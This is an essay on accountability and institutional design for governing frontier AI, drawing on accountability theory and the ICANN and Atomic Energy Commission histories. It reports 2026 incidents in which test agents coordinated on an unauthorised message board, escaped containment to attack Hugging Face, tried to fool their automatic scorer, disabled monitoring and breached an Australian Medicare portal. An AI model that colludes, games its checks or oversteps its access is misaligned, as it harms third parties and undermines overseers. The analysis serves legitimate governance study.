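# Designing institutions to govern advanced AI when it is a product, a weapon and public infrastructure

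## What the institution has to manage

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many different tasks, such as drafting a contract, writing a computer program or operating a web browser. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, so only a few organisations attempt it. Those that train the most capable general models of their time, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers.

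Some researchers, officials and developers believe that advanced AI systems, or their successors, could cause human extinction or end human control over the future. Others regard that as speculation or salesmanship. Meanwhile, companies sell the models, armed forces and public agencies use them, and developers use them to help build the next generation. Proposals for overseeing these activities include chartered companies, regulators, state laboratories and international consortia. Many of the proposed bodies are hybrid institutions, which mix public and private ownership, money, purposes or powers. Anyone designing or judging such an institution first needs to know what it should prevent.

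### Extinction, and what falls short of it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, excluded disasters from which humanity could eventually recover, even one as horrible as a world war with conventional weapons. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, later specified that the extinction must be premature. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity anyway, so only dying out early counts as a catastrophe. The second half of the definition, which matters at least as much to an institution, covers cases where people survive, even in large numbers, but live under a tyranny or a set of machines that nobody could ever remove.

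Loss of control is the danger that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) takes this definition from Bengio and colleagues and adds that some such cases would marginalise people rather than kill them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes scenarios in which people cede control passively, as AI systems gradually gain economic and governmental influence.

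The more dramatic version starts with misalignment, in which a model's goals conflict with its developer's intentions. Training can produce it by accident. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Preventing such failures in general remains an open scientific problem. But how much harm follows depends partly on things an institution can decide: how critical the systems a model touches are, what access it has to networks and computing power, and what permission it has to spend money or run code.

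Catastrophic misuse does not require a misaligned model. Someone could ask for help with a pathogen or an attack on a power grid, and the model could provide it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) focuses on misuse by terrorist groups and small pariah states. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

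Anyone who uses AI to seize power will probably have legitimate access to it. *AI-enabled coups*, by the research group Forethought, names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. A coup ordinarily needs many conspirators, any of whom can refuse or talk, but *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that a small group with highly advanced AI could do without most of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a slower, economic route, in which a country or company turns a temporary lead into permanent dominance, for example by shaping regulation while it has the influence to do so. Concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe, though. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that anyone who predicts one must explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction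 fail.

The safeguards against these dangers conflict, so a designer has to check which dangers each one makes worse. Putting all frontier work inside one heavily secured laboratory would make theft and misuse harder, but it would also give a single director or president the exclusive access that Forethought fears. Spreading the work among many developers would make such exclusive access less likely but theft and misuse easier.

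### Four roles, one model

People build and use advanced AI as a commercial product, a research programme, a military capability and public infrastructure. By 2026 frontier models had entered all four roles, though the evidence is uneven. By Bengio and colleagues' count, almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI in daily life and work in February 2026. In December the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that frontier models were writing their own internal code, which makes them part of the research programme as well as its result. The military role became public the same year, when Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the current administration calls the Department of War) quarrelled over the terms on which the armed forces could use Anthropic's models.

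AI's role as infrastructure is the hardest of the three to establish. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described AI as already in use in settings from healthcare to critical infrastructure. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) lists service delivery, inspection, fraud detection and support for adjudication among the uses that public bodies are under pressure to adopt. But public bodies can be under pressure to adopt AI without depending on it, and a list of uses does not show how many services would stop if a model went offline.

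Governments have handled dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, since the 1940s. Hendrycks and colleagues think nuclear, chemical and biological technologies are the right comparison for AI. The comparison partly holds. Nuclear inspectors can track uranium, and a weapons programme needs large plants that are hard to hide. The specialised chips that developers use to train AI models are a partial equivalent.

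The comparison becomes weaker once training is over. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, calls AI "omni-use": one model can serve as a medical research tool or a weapons design assistant, and a user switches between the two by typing a different request. A developer can put different safeguards on the versions it sells to hospitals and to an army, but both versions may use the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Weights are also easy to copy. If a developer publishes them, nobody can recall them, and running a copy costs far less than training a model.

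Rules also become outdated quickly. Much of the recent improvement in AI has come after initial training, from refining models and giving them more computing power during use. A rule based only on the scale of training will miss this, as Xavier points out. Testing before release has become less dependable because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Wallsten concedes that cyberattacks, biotechnology and finance each share some of these features, but claims that AI combines them in one general-purpose tool, while frontier training stays concentrated enough for governments to fight over it.

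### Why judgement after the fact comes too late

The public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A court, regulator, board or legislature can be a forum, and so, in a looser sense, can a market. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) notes that researchers on algorithmic accountability widely draw on this model.

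Bovens does not count transparency as accountability, because information can be public without any particular body scrutinising it. He also requires that consequences be possible, though a different body may impose them. For example, an ombudsman may expose waste, and parliament may then put pressure on the minister. In 2025, twelve AI companies published or updated safety frameworks describing how they plan to manage risk. By Bovens's definition, the companies have at most begun to explain themselves. Whether they are accountable depends on who can question them about the plans and what happens if the answers are bad.

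Bovens describes accountability as retrospective by nature, since people account for their conduct after the fact. That is tolerable for most hazards. Societies learned to manage fires, car crashes and epidemics by suffering them repeatedly. Bostrom argued in 2002 that this method cannot work for existential risks, because nobody learns from the first failure, and that institutions developed to manage other hazards may not be suited to these.

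A lawsuit for damages needs a surviving plaintiff, a working court and a defendant who can pay, and a company would run out of money in a disaster far smaller than extinction. To use invented figures, if a company worth $1 trillion runs a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, the expected loss to the world is $100 billion. A court can take at most the whole company, so the company's expected bill is $1 billion, a hundredth of the expected harm. Fines have the same limit, and after an extinction the company would pay nothing. The owners would die too, which gives them some reason to be careful, but each of them weighs a small share of humanity's loss against profits that go to the owners alone. Bostrom makes the more general point that reducing existential risk is a global public good, which markets may supply too little of.

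Elections let voters remove a government once they have seen its results. They are little help against a seizure of power, which is meant to make the next election irrelevant, or against the publication of an AI model's weights, which a new majority cannot undo.

Accountability can still help here if it starts early. Bovens observes that actors anticipate bad verdicts and adjust beforehand. He also notes that parliamentary committees, such as Denmark's very active committee on European affairs, can make ministers justify their positions before they leave for negotiations in Brussels. Similarly, a regulator could fine a developer for skipping a test, and a board could demand a justification before a large training run begins. An institution for existential risk has to attach its questions and penalties to steps that come before the harm: training, internal use, the grant of new permissions,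 and release.

### Whether the risk is real

All this assumes a danger that nobody can estimate from past cases. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that he saw a one-in-four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", and the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the pursuit of superintelligence (AI that exceeds human-level intelligence) to Russian roulette. Both remarks, which the Associated Press carried in December 2026, are expert judgements rather than measurements.

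Some assessments are more cautious. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends before December 2025, concluded that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for loss of control, and that nobody could yet tell whether trends were leading towards it. That conclusion has become less secure since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. But a break-in is much less serious than an irreversible loss of control. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which cites the incident, still treats its hypothesis about conflict and loss of control as the most speculative of three.

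*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread through society slowly, as electricity did, and that drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence would do damage of their own. Other skeptics suspect the motives behind calls for regulation. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to obtain regulation that suited it. His charge was regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves those it regulates instead of the public. President Trump has objected to measures that might hinder the industry and has encouraged companies to police themselves.

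The suspicion is worth taking seriously because large firms can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. Wallsten lists the chance that governance increases concentration among the reasons his own proposal might be wrong. He also reports Steven Callander's argument that officials regulating a new industry are in a race to learn enough to act before the industry gains enough political power to shape the rules. That is a reason to avoid both hasty rules and long delays. A self-serving warning can still be true, so people who gain nothing from the answer should check it.

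Bostrom argues that a low risk estimate should not be too reassuring, because the analysis behind it may be wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The total is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 11 in a million, and ten of those eleven come from the possible mistake. The reasoning is valid, but it would work for almost any frightening story, and the result depends mostly on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which has the least evidence behind it. The argument gives a reason to spend something on precaution but does not show how much.

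Much of this work is worth doing even if those who doubt the risk of extinction are right. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI, and that in one competition an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Somebody still has to decide who may use the strongest cyber capabilities, and to test models before release. A company whose intelligence analysis and cyberweapons rival a state's, without a state's checks and balances, is a constitutional problem even if nobody dies. Governments would also still depend on vendors, and Xavier insists that they cannot shift their responsibility onto them, so an agency that pays benefits through a commercial model needs a fallback and some right to inspect the arrangement. The case for a power to delay one dangerous release doesn't depend on extinction risk either, but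 the most drastic and expensive measures, above all a standing power to halt frontier training everywhere, would lose most of their justification.

### The order of decisions

Each decision narrows the next. A designer has to begin with who answers to whom in each of the four roles, because a forum that works for a product may have no standing over a weapon. The designer then decides which roles one body may combine, such as selling a model and certifying it. The next decision is ownership. A private company can bind itself by charter, a state can take some or all of the shares, or several states and investors can share control, and each choice changes who has a reason to ignore problems. The owner then agrees the terms of military use with the armed forces and takes on the duties of running something the public cannot do without. Inspection can be designed only once these interests are known,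 because the inspector must be independent of all of them. Stop authority, the recognised power to halt training, internal use or release of a model, comes last because it depends on all the earlier decisions. Whoever holds it needs the inspectors' information, no stake in continuing, and enough standing that the developer, the customers and the armed forces will obey.

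## Working out who answers to whom in each role

An accountability map is a table that sets out, for each role, which forum a developer answers to, what that forum can see, what it can impose, and whom it leaves out. The last column needs the most thought, because every forum acts for some people and not others. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) distinguishes two models of accountability. In the delegation model, powerful people answer to those who entrusted them with power, as managers answer to shareholders. In the participation model, they answer to the people their actions affect. Most existing forums for AI developers follow the delegation model, but an existential risk falls mainly on people who never delegated power to a developer.

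| Role | Main forums | What they can see | What they can impose | Whom they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial product | Shareholders, customers, courts | Accounts, the product's behaviour, evidence in lawsuits | Lower share price, lost sales, damages | Third parties who neither own nor buy |
| Research programme | Peers, funders | Published results, grant reports | Rejection, lost reputation, lost funding | Everyone outside, if the work is secret |
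| Military capability | Commanders, legislators | Classified records, for those with clearance | Orders, discipline, budget cuts | The public, and foreign civilians |
| Public infrastructure | The agency that buys the service, its minister | Service failures, whatever the contract lets them inspect | New contract terms, a change of supplier | Users who cannot leave |

### Whom each forum leaves out

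A company that sells a model is held accountable by the same means as any other company. Mueller (2009), in *ICANN Inc*, lists these as owners or members, competition, and supervision by courts or public authorities. Customers have started to sue. Batt and Dinçer (2025), in *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, describe seven new product liability suits in which users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, or their families claimed the chatbot had caused psychological harm.

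Third parties are in a weaker position than customers because they have no business to take elsewhere and no contract that entitles them to information. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The people at the school had no way to demand such a report before the shooting.

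Outside scientists can try to reproduce a published result, and a public funder can refuse the next grant, but neither can do much about work that a company keeps to itself. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used and that the company never meant to release. There was no paper for peers to review or product for customers to refuse, and the company funded the work itself. Its role as a researcher therefore made it answerable to no one beyond those it already answered to as a business.

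In the military role, commanders see the most and can act at once, but they also wanted the capability. Legislators are more detached, and they can refuse funding and question officials in closed session. But a member who learns something disturbing there cannot repeat it to voters, and colleagues who were not in the room have to rely on the member's account. Foreign civilians, who may bear the consequences, rarely have any standing.

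AI is harder to leave when it is infrastructure than when it is a product. Someone who dislikes a writing assistant can cancel the subscription, but someone whose benefits agency runs on a commercial model cannot choose another agency. That person can complain, and can vote every few years, but neither gives them access to the vendor, whose contract is with the agency. The agency can question the vendor, but it has little leverage if it cannot switch quickly either.

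### ICANN and the five meanings of accountability

The history of ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a reason for caution about filling these gaps by adding forums until nobody is left out. ICANN is a private non-profit corporation, founded in 1998, that administers the internet's address directory. It worked under an agreement with the US government until 2016. Mueller argues that none of the three usual checks on a company applies to it.

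People who complained about ICANN's accountability meant different things by it. In *Pathologies of Accountability*, Koppell (2005) separates five meanings. An organisation is transparent if it reveals the facts of its performance, and liable if it faces consequences for that performance. It is controllable if it does what its principal (such as a legislature) wants, responsible if it follows the law and other rules, and responsive if it meets the needs of the people it serves.

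Different ideas of accountability can conflict. A body that obeys the government may have to disappoint its users, and one that follows its rules strictly may have to disappoint both the government and users. Koppell argues that conflicting expectations make an organisation less effective, a condition he calls "multiple accountabilities disorder". The organisation's leaders try to satisfy one idea of accountability, draw criticism from people who hold another, and change course.

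ICANN's early years fit the diagnosis fairly well. In 2000 it let internet users around the world elect five of its directors, which made it more responsive to them, but in 2002 its board approved a reform that abolished those seats. The US government still expected a stable body that kept to its agreement, and the companies that sold domain names negotiated the terms that mattered most to them in private contracts. Mueller describes how ICANN kept answering complaints about accountability with more opportunities for comment, review and participation. People who comment can give the board information, but can't impose anything on it if it ignores them.

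But the internet's address directory kept working. The economists Thomas Lenard and Larry White, who were worried about ICANN's lack of external accountability, conceded that it had made no major missteps in 16 years. *ICANN Chair Responds to TPI’s ICANN Accountability Concerns* reprints their article with Crocker's replies as ICANN's chair. The case is good evidence that conflicting expectations make an institution lose time and trust, but weak evidence that they cause operational failure. It also concerns a single organisation whose mistakes were mostly reversible.

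An AI regulator might not have that luxury. Suppose the law requires it to publish its findings, follow the president's directions, apply a fixed safety test and keep hospitals supplied with the models they use. One of those models then fails the test, but the hospitals need it, the president wants it left running, and publishing the flaw would help attackers. The regulator cannot fulfil all of its duties, and it will lose days deciding which to put first unless the law has already ranked them. Adding forums makes such conflicts more likely, so a designer who adds one should also say which forum prevails.

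### Many hands at OpenAI

The map also has to show who inside the organisation must do the explaining. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, which is that when many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. The break-in at Hugging Face shows how this happens at a frontier developer.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It had disabled some safeguards to measure their full ability and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The models ran as agents, which use software tools and take many steps without human direction. They found a way to exchange messages on an unauthorised message board, and then a way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation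 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Several people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent use a message board and get forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to a hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July other responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over an internal service. They took the service offline and repaired it. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for that response did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant that agents were communicating. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

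Thompson preferred to assign responsibility by asking what each person did, and what each knew or should have known. He rejected two easy alternatives. Blaming whoever is at the top would, in this case, mean blaming leaders who lacked a fact that people below them knew. Blaming the whole organisation gives no individual much reason to behave differently next time. To judge individuals as Thompson proposed, a forum needs a record of who received each warning and who had the authority to act on it. OpenAI has promised to specify who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve its return. The promise is sensible, but it came after the event and the company can revise it.

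### What the forums learned, and when

Hugging Face discovered the attack and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were involved, and disclosed this the next day. By then Hugging Face had long contained the threat and the FBI knew of it, according to Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026). Every forum with authority over OpenAI was therefore late in starting to hold it to account for the attack.

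The board was the closest forum. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was regularly briefing the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of its controlling foundation. A board has the strongest powers of any forum here, since it can give orders to a company's leaders or replace them. But it hears mostly what management tells it, and management did not understand what had happened until 20 July.

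The outside investigators saw more of the raw evidence. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, took no payment from it and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They could correct an important claim OpenAI had made in July, that the models were trying to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

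Their inquiry, though, concentrated on 7 to 13 July and excluded the incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. Those exclusions cover most of what a forum would need to work out who, among the many involved, was responsible for what. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators reported that they had noted any redaction important to their conclusions. They could only publish their findings, so in Bovens's terms they helped other forums but could not hold OpenAI to account themselves.

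State attorneys general had real powers, but legislators had written most of them for other purposes. In August a coalition of 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop the tests until it could run them safely, according to the Iowa Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*. OpenAI could refuse, and although it slowed its development that month, it did so by its own decision. Alabama then opened an investigation under its consumer protection law, which suits this case poorly because no consumer had bought the prototype and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or on its products.

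California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and followed it with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. One claim, again under consumer law, is that OpenAI misled the public about safety. The other is public nuisance, which covers harm to a community. It fits the case better because it can protect people who never dealt with OpenAI. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

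The power to question OpenAI gave investigators information that the public lacked. According to the complaint, OpenAI told them about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. The Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô reported these figures in *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026). These are allegations, and not all the incidents were cyberattacks. But if the figures are right, a reader who relied on OpenAI's publications would have known about roughly a third of the cases.

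The size of the penalty is harder to judge. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), and the suit names two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. In the autumn, OpenAI was spending more than that every day on reviewing its agents' past activity. A court could count many more violations, for example one for each person whom OpenAI misled. Even so, the order to change its practices and the loss of profits would probably matter more than the penalty.

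The lawsuit also creates the kind of conflict Koppell described. Part of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, including an October report that internal agents had been able to disable monitoring. A developer that expects to be sued over what it discloses has a reason to investigate less or write less down. Lawmakers can reduce that incentive by making reports compulsory and punishing concealment more heavily than the incident itself. But if they promise immunity in exchange for reports, the people who were harmed may lose their legal remedy.

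California also benefits financially from AI companies. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The state sued anyway, which is evidence that the industry has not simply captured it. Still, a court order that drove OpenAI elsewhere would cost California a good deal, and a map of who answers to whom should record that. Delaware's Department of Justice, by contrast, approved OpenAI's for-profit restructuring in 2025 and served a subpoena about a year later (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

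The federal forums were less visible. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the break-in in September. A Senate committee can summon witnesses and propose laws, but it cannot fine anyone. On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed a wider investigation of several AI developers. The FTC can demand documents and sue over unfair or deceptive practices, though it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence. It normally keeps investigations confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much it has learned.

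### How Australia found out

All these forums are American, but on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records, and that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor. The case is useful because of the delay.

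Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the sequence of events from almost 100 pages of messages that the government released in November. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, during a retrospective review of agent activity. On 10 September, 29 days later, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours after it was sent. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email and 92 days after the breach.

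OpenAI therefore caused most, but not all, of the delay. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand the facts first. He also said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Services Australia treated it in much the same way. Its security staff spent days checking the flaw and rated the incident as low impact. Nobody there had told the AI Safety Institute by the time an adviser to the responsible minister asked about it. The adviser suggested telling the institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised". Officials acted because they expected questions, a motive Bovens would recognise.

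The same messages show that a government can prefer to keep a breach quiet. The agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. There are good reasons to keep a vulnerability secret until someone has fixed it. But under such an agreement the public, whose data the portal summarised, would have had to learn about the breach from two parties that both had reason to be embarrassed by it.

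Australia had few means of discovering the breach itself. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed it might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The Straits Times's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, declined to appear at the hearing. A parliamentary committee in Sydney can embarrass a company based in California, recommend laws and threaten its access to the Australian market, but it cannot easily compel its chief executive to attend.

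OpenAI has since changed its practice, and Kwon said it had told New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours. That is a large improvement, but it is voluntary. The Australian government is considering making reports of AI-related security incidents compulsory, which OpenAI says it would welcome. To prevent a repeat, the rule would have to set a deadline that runs from when a developer first suspects a breach rather than from when it finishes investigating, and name an office that must receive the report and pass it on. Even then, the rule would not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI had apparently not noticed the breach.

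## Deciding which roles one body may hold

A frontier developer sells its models and also decides whether they are safe enough to release. A government department could promote AI, buy it and police it. Combining roles has advantages, since the people who build or use a technology usually know most about its faults, and a single body avoids negotiations between separate ones. The danger is that the body will put its other work ahead of restraint whenever the two conflict. Bribery or capture could cause this, but it can also happen when officials are honest.

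### Ten units of effort

The standard explanation comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a principal wants work done and an agent does it. The agent has several tasks that draw on the same supply of effort, and the principal can measure some of them better than others. One of their examples is a teacher paid according to her pupils' test scores in basic skills. Critics of such schemes expect her to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the test does not cover.

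Some invented figures show how the model works. Suppose an official on a fixed salary is content to do ten units of work a week. Each unit can go to processing applications, which anyone can count, or to looking for hidden dangers, which nobody can measure. The two tasks are equally tiring. The agency then offers a bonus of $100 for each unit spent on applications. Moving a unit from dangers to applications earns the official $100 and takes no extra effort, so all ten units go to applications. The official may work an eleventh unit to earn more, but that goes to applications too. If the value to the public is the units spent on one task multiplied by the units spent on the other, ten units on applications produce 10 × 0 = 0, whereas an even split would have produced 5 × 5 = 25.

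Halving the bonus changes nothing, because $50 is still more than zero. Removing it helps, because an official on a flat salary has no reason to prefer either task and will follow an instruction to divide the week evenly. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential, a fixed wage is the best of the contracts they consider, even if the agent does not mind financial risk.

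Most officials care about their work to some extent, so weakening the incentive to work on applications gradually shifts their effort toward looking for dangers. Suppose the first unit of effort spent looking for dangers gives an official satisfaction worth $90, the second $70, the third $50, the fourth $30 and the fifth $10. If each unit spent on applications earns a $60 bonus, the official will spend two units looking for dangers, and cutting the bonus to $20 raises that to four.

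Better measurement would also help. If the agency could measure both tasks equally well, it could pay the same for both, and the official would lose nothing by dividing effort evenly between them. But a poor measure makes pay depend partly on luck, and a cautious official wants compensation for that risk. In the model, this compensation rises with the variance of the measure and with the square of the bonus, so doubling the bonus quadruples the compensation.

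Preventing rare disasters is among the hardest kinds of agency performance to measure. Suppose a careless agency allows a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster each year and a careful agency allows one in 10,000. Over 30 years, the careless agency has a 97% chance of a clean record and the careful one has a 99.7% chance. A legislature that looked only at accidents probably could not tell them apart within a generation.

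The principal can avoid the difficulty by separating the jobs, hiring a second official on a flat salary who only looks for dangers and letting the first keep the bonus. Each task then gets ten units. Holmstrom and Milgrom show, in a version of the model with two identical agents, that one person should be responsible for each task, and that the tasks that are easiest to measure should go into one job and the hardest into the other. This result assumes that the principal can divide tasks freely, which they admit is not always possible, because a worker on piece rates can always sacrifice care for speed.

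Barring an official from conflicting activities is a cheaper alternative to creating a second post. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, when an agent's work is hard to measure, it is better to restrict what else the agent may do. They offer this as an explanation of why bureaucracies have so many rigid rules. By the same reasoning, a safety official should not own shares in a developer, and a government that owns such shares should worry that its stake will influence its own regulator.

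The supporting evidence comes mostly from commerce. Fast-food chains let franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales revenue, but typically give the managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants no explicit incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a manager with a large bonus would neglect the long-term value of a restaurant that belongs to someone else. This example fits the model well, but restaurants are very different from regulators.

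### From employees to agencies

Biber (2009), a law professor, applied the model to US federal agencies in *Too Many Things to Do*. Congress can reward an agency with a larger budget or punish it by summoning its head to an unpleasant hearing, though it does not pay the agency per permit. Biber predicts that agencies will neglect a goal if it is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easier to measure. The conflict matters because goals that support each other do not compete for effort.

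Biber argues that this will happen even if the agency's staff share Congress's aims and no industry has captured the agency. Safeguards aimed only at capture, such as barring officials from taking jobs in the industry, would therefore not solve this problem.

Biber's main case is the US Forest Service. In 1960 Congress told it to manage the national forests for recreation, water and wildlife as well as timber. Biber does not accuse anyone of bad faith, but the Service remained strongly committed to timber for years, partly because it was slow to collect information about anything else. It gave the other goals much more weight only in the later 1980s and 1990s, when its workforce had become more varied.

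Biber raises an objection to his own account. Congress kept asking for more timber sales when it set the budget, so the Forest Service may have been doing what Congress really wanted. He replies that the Service's own culture also held it back, and that in many other cases Congress has been dissatisfied with an agency's priorities and tried to change them. The objection still matters for AI because, if a president and a legislature want growth above all, an agency that neglects safety is following their instructions, and reorganising it won't change those instructions.

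Frontier developers fit Biber's conditions closely because they can count revenue, users and days until the next release, but not the disasters that a delay prevented.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) combined more of these roles than any AI agency yet does. Congress created it in 1946 to run the country's nuclear programme. *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*, an official pamphlet, describes how the agency concentrated in its early years on military work, which produced nuclear weapons and made possible a fleet of nuclear submarines and ships. The AEC also supported research in science and medicine.

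A 1954 law made commercial nuclear power possible and gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the job of both encouraging it and regulating its safety. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*, the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements heavy enough to inhibit the industry's growth. The remaining danger was harder to measure than the number of reactors because assessing it required judgement.

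Critics in the 1960s charged that the rules were too weak. In *Containing the Atom*, the historian Walker devotes chapters to disputes over building reactors in cities and near earthquake faults, the emergency cooling of larger reactors, and the heat that power stations released into the environment. Some doubts came from inside the AEC. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019) recounts how Dan Ford, an activist, brought the case of the Pilgrim reactor in Massachusetts to the Union of Concerned Scientists. He pointed out that the AEC's own Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards thought the reactor would release too much radioactive material into the air. The committee's members could evidently recognise a problem, but their role was to advise.

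Before Congress broke up the AEC, the agency tried to separate regulation from development internally. In 1961 it put regulation under a director separate from the general manager in charge of development, and in 1963 it moved the two operations to different places. The director and the general manager still answered to the same commissioners. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), a report on the bill that became the law, observed that the commission's development work had many times the money, staff and facilities of its regulatory work. The commissioners therefore left daily regulation to the director and spent their time on new technology.

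In 1973 the AEC itself asked for its roles to be separated by law. President Gerald Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974, and two new agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over most of the AEC's other work and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

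### What the split changed

The new commissioners were responsible only for regulation, and they had more money for it. The Senate committee expected the regulator's staff to grow from 1,400 to 1,923 within a year and its operating budget from $54.4 million to $125.4 million. The largest increases were for reactor safety and safety research. The regulators had previously relied for research on the AEC's development side, which managed it through outside contractors working mostly in AEC facilities. The original bill would have largely kept this arrangement, but the committee insisted that the regulator have its own research staff and access to the government's laboratories. An AI regulator that had to borrow all its experts and computing power from developers would have the kind of dependence the committee wanted to end.

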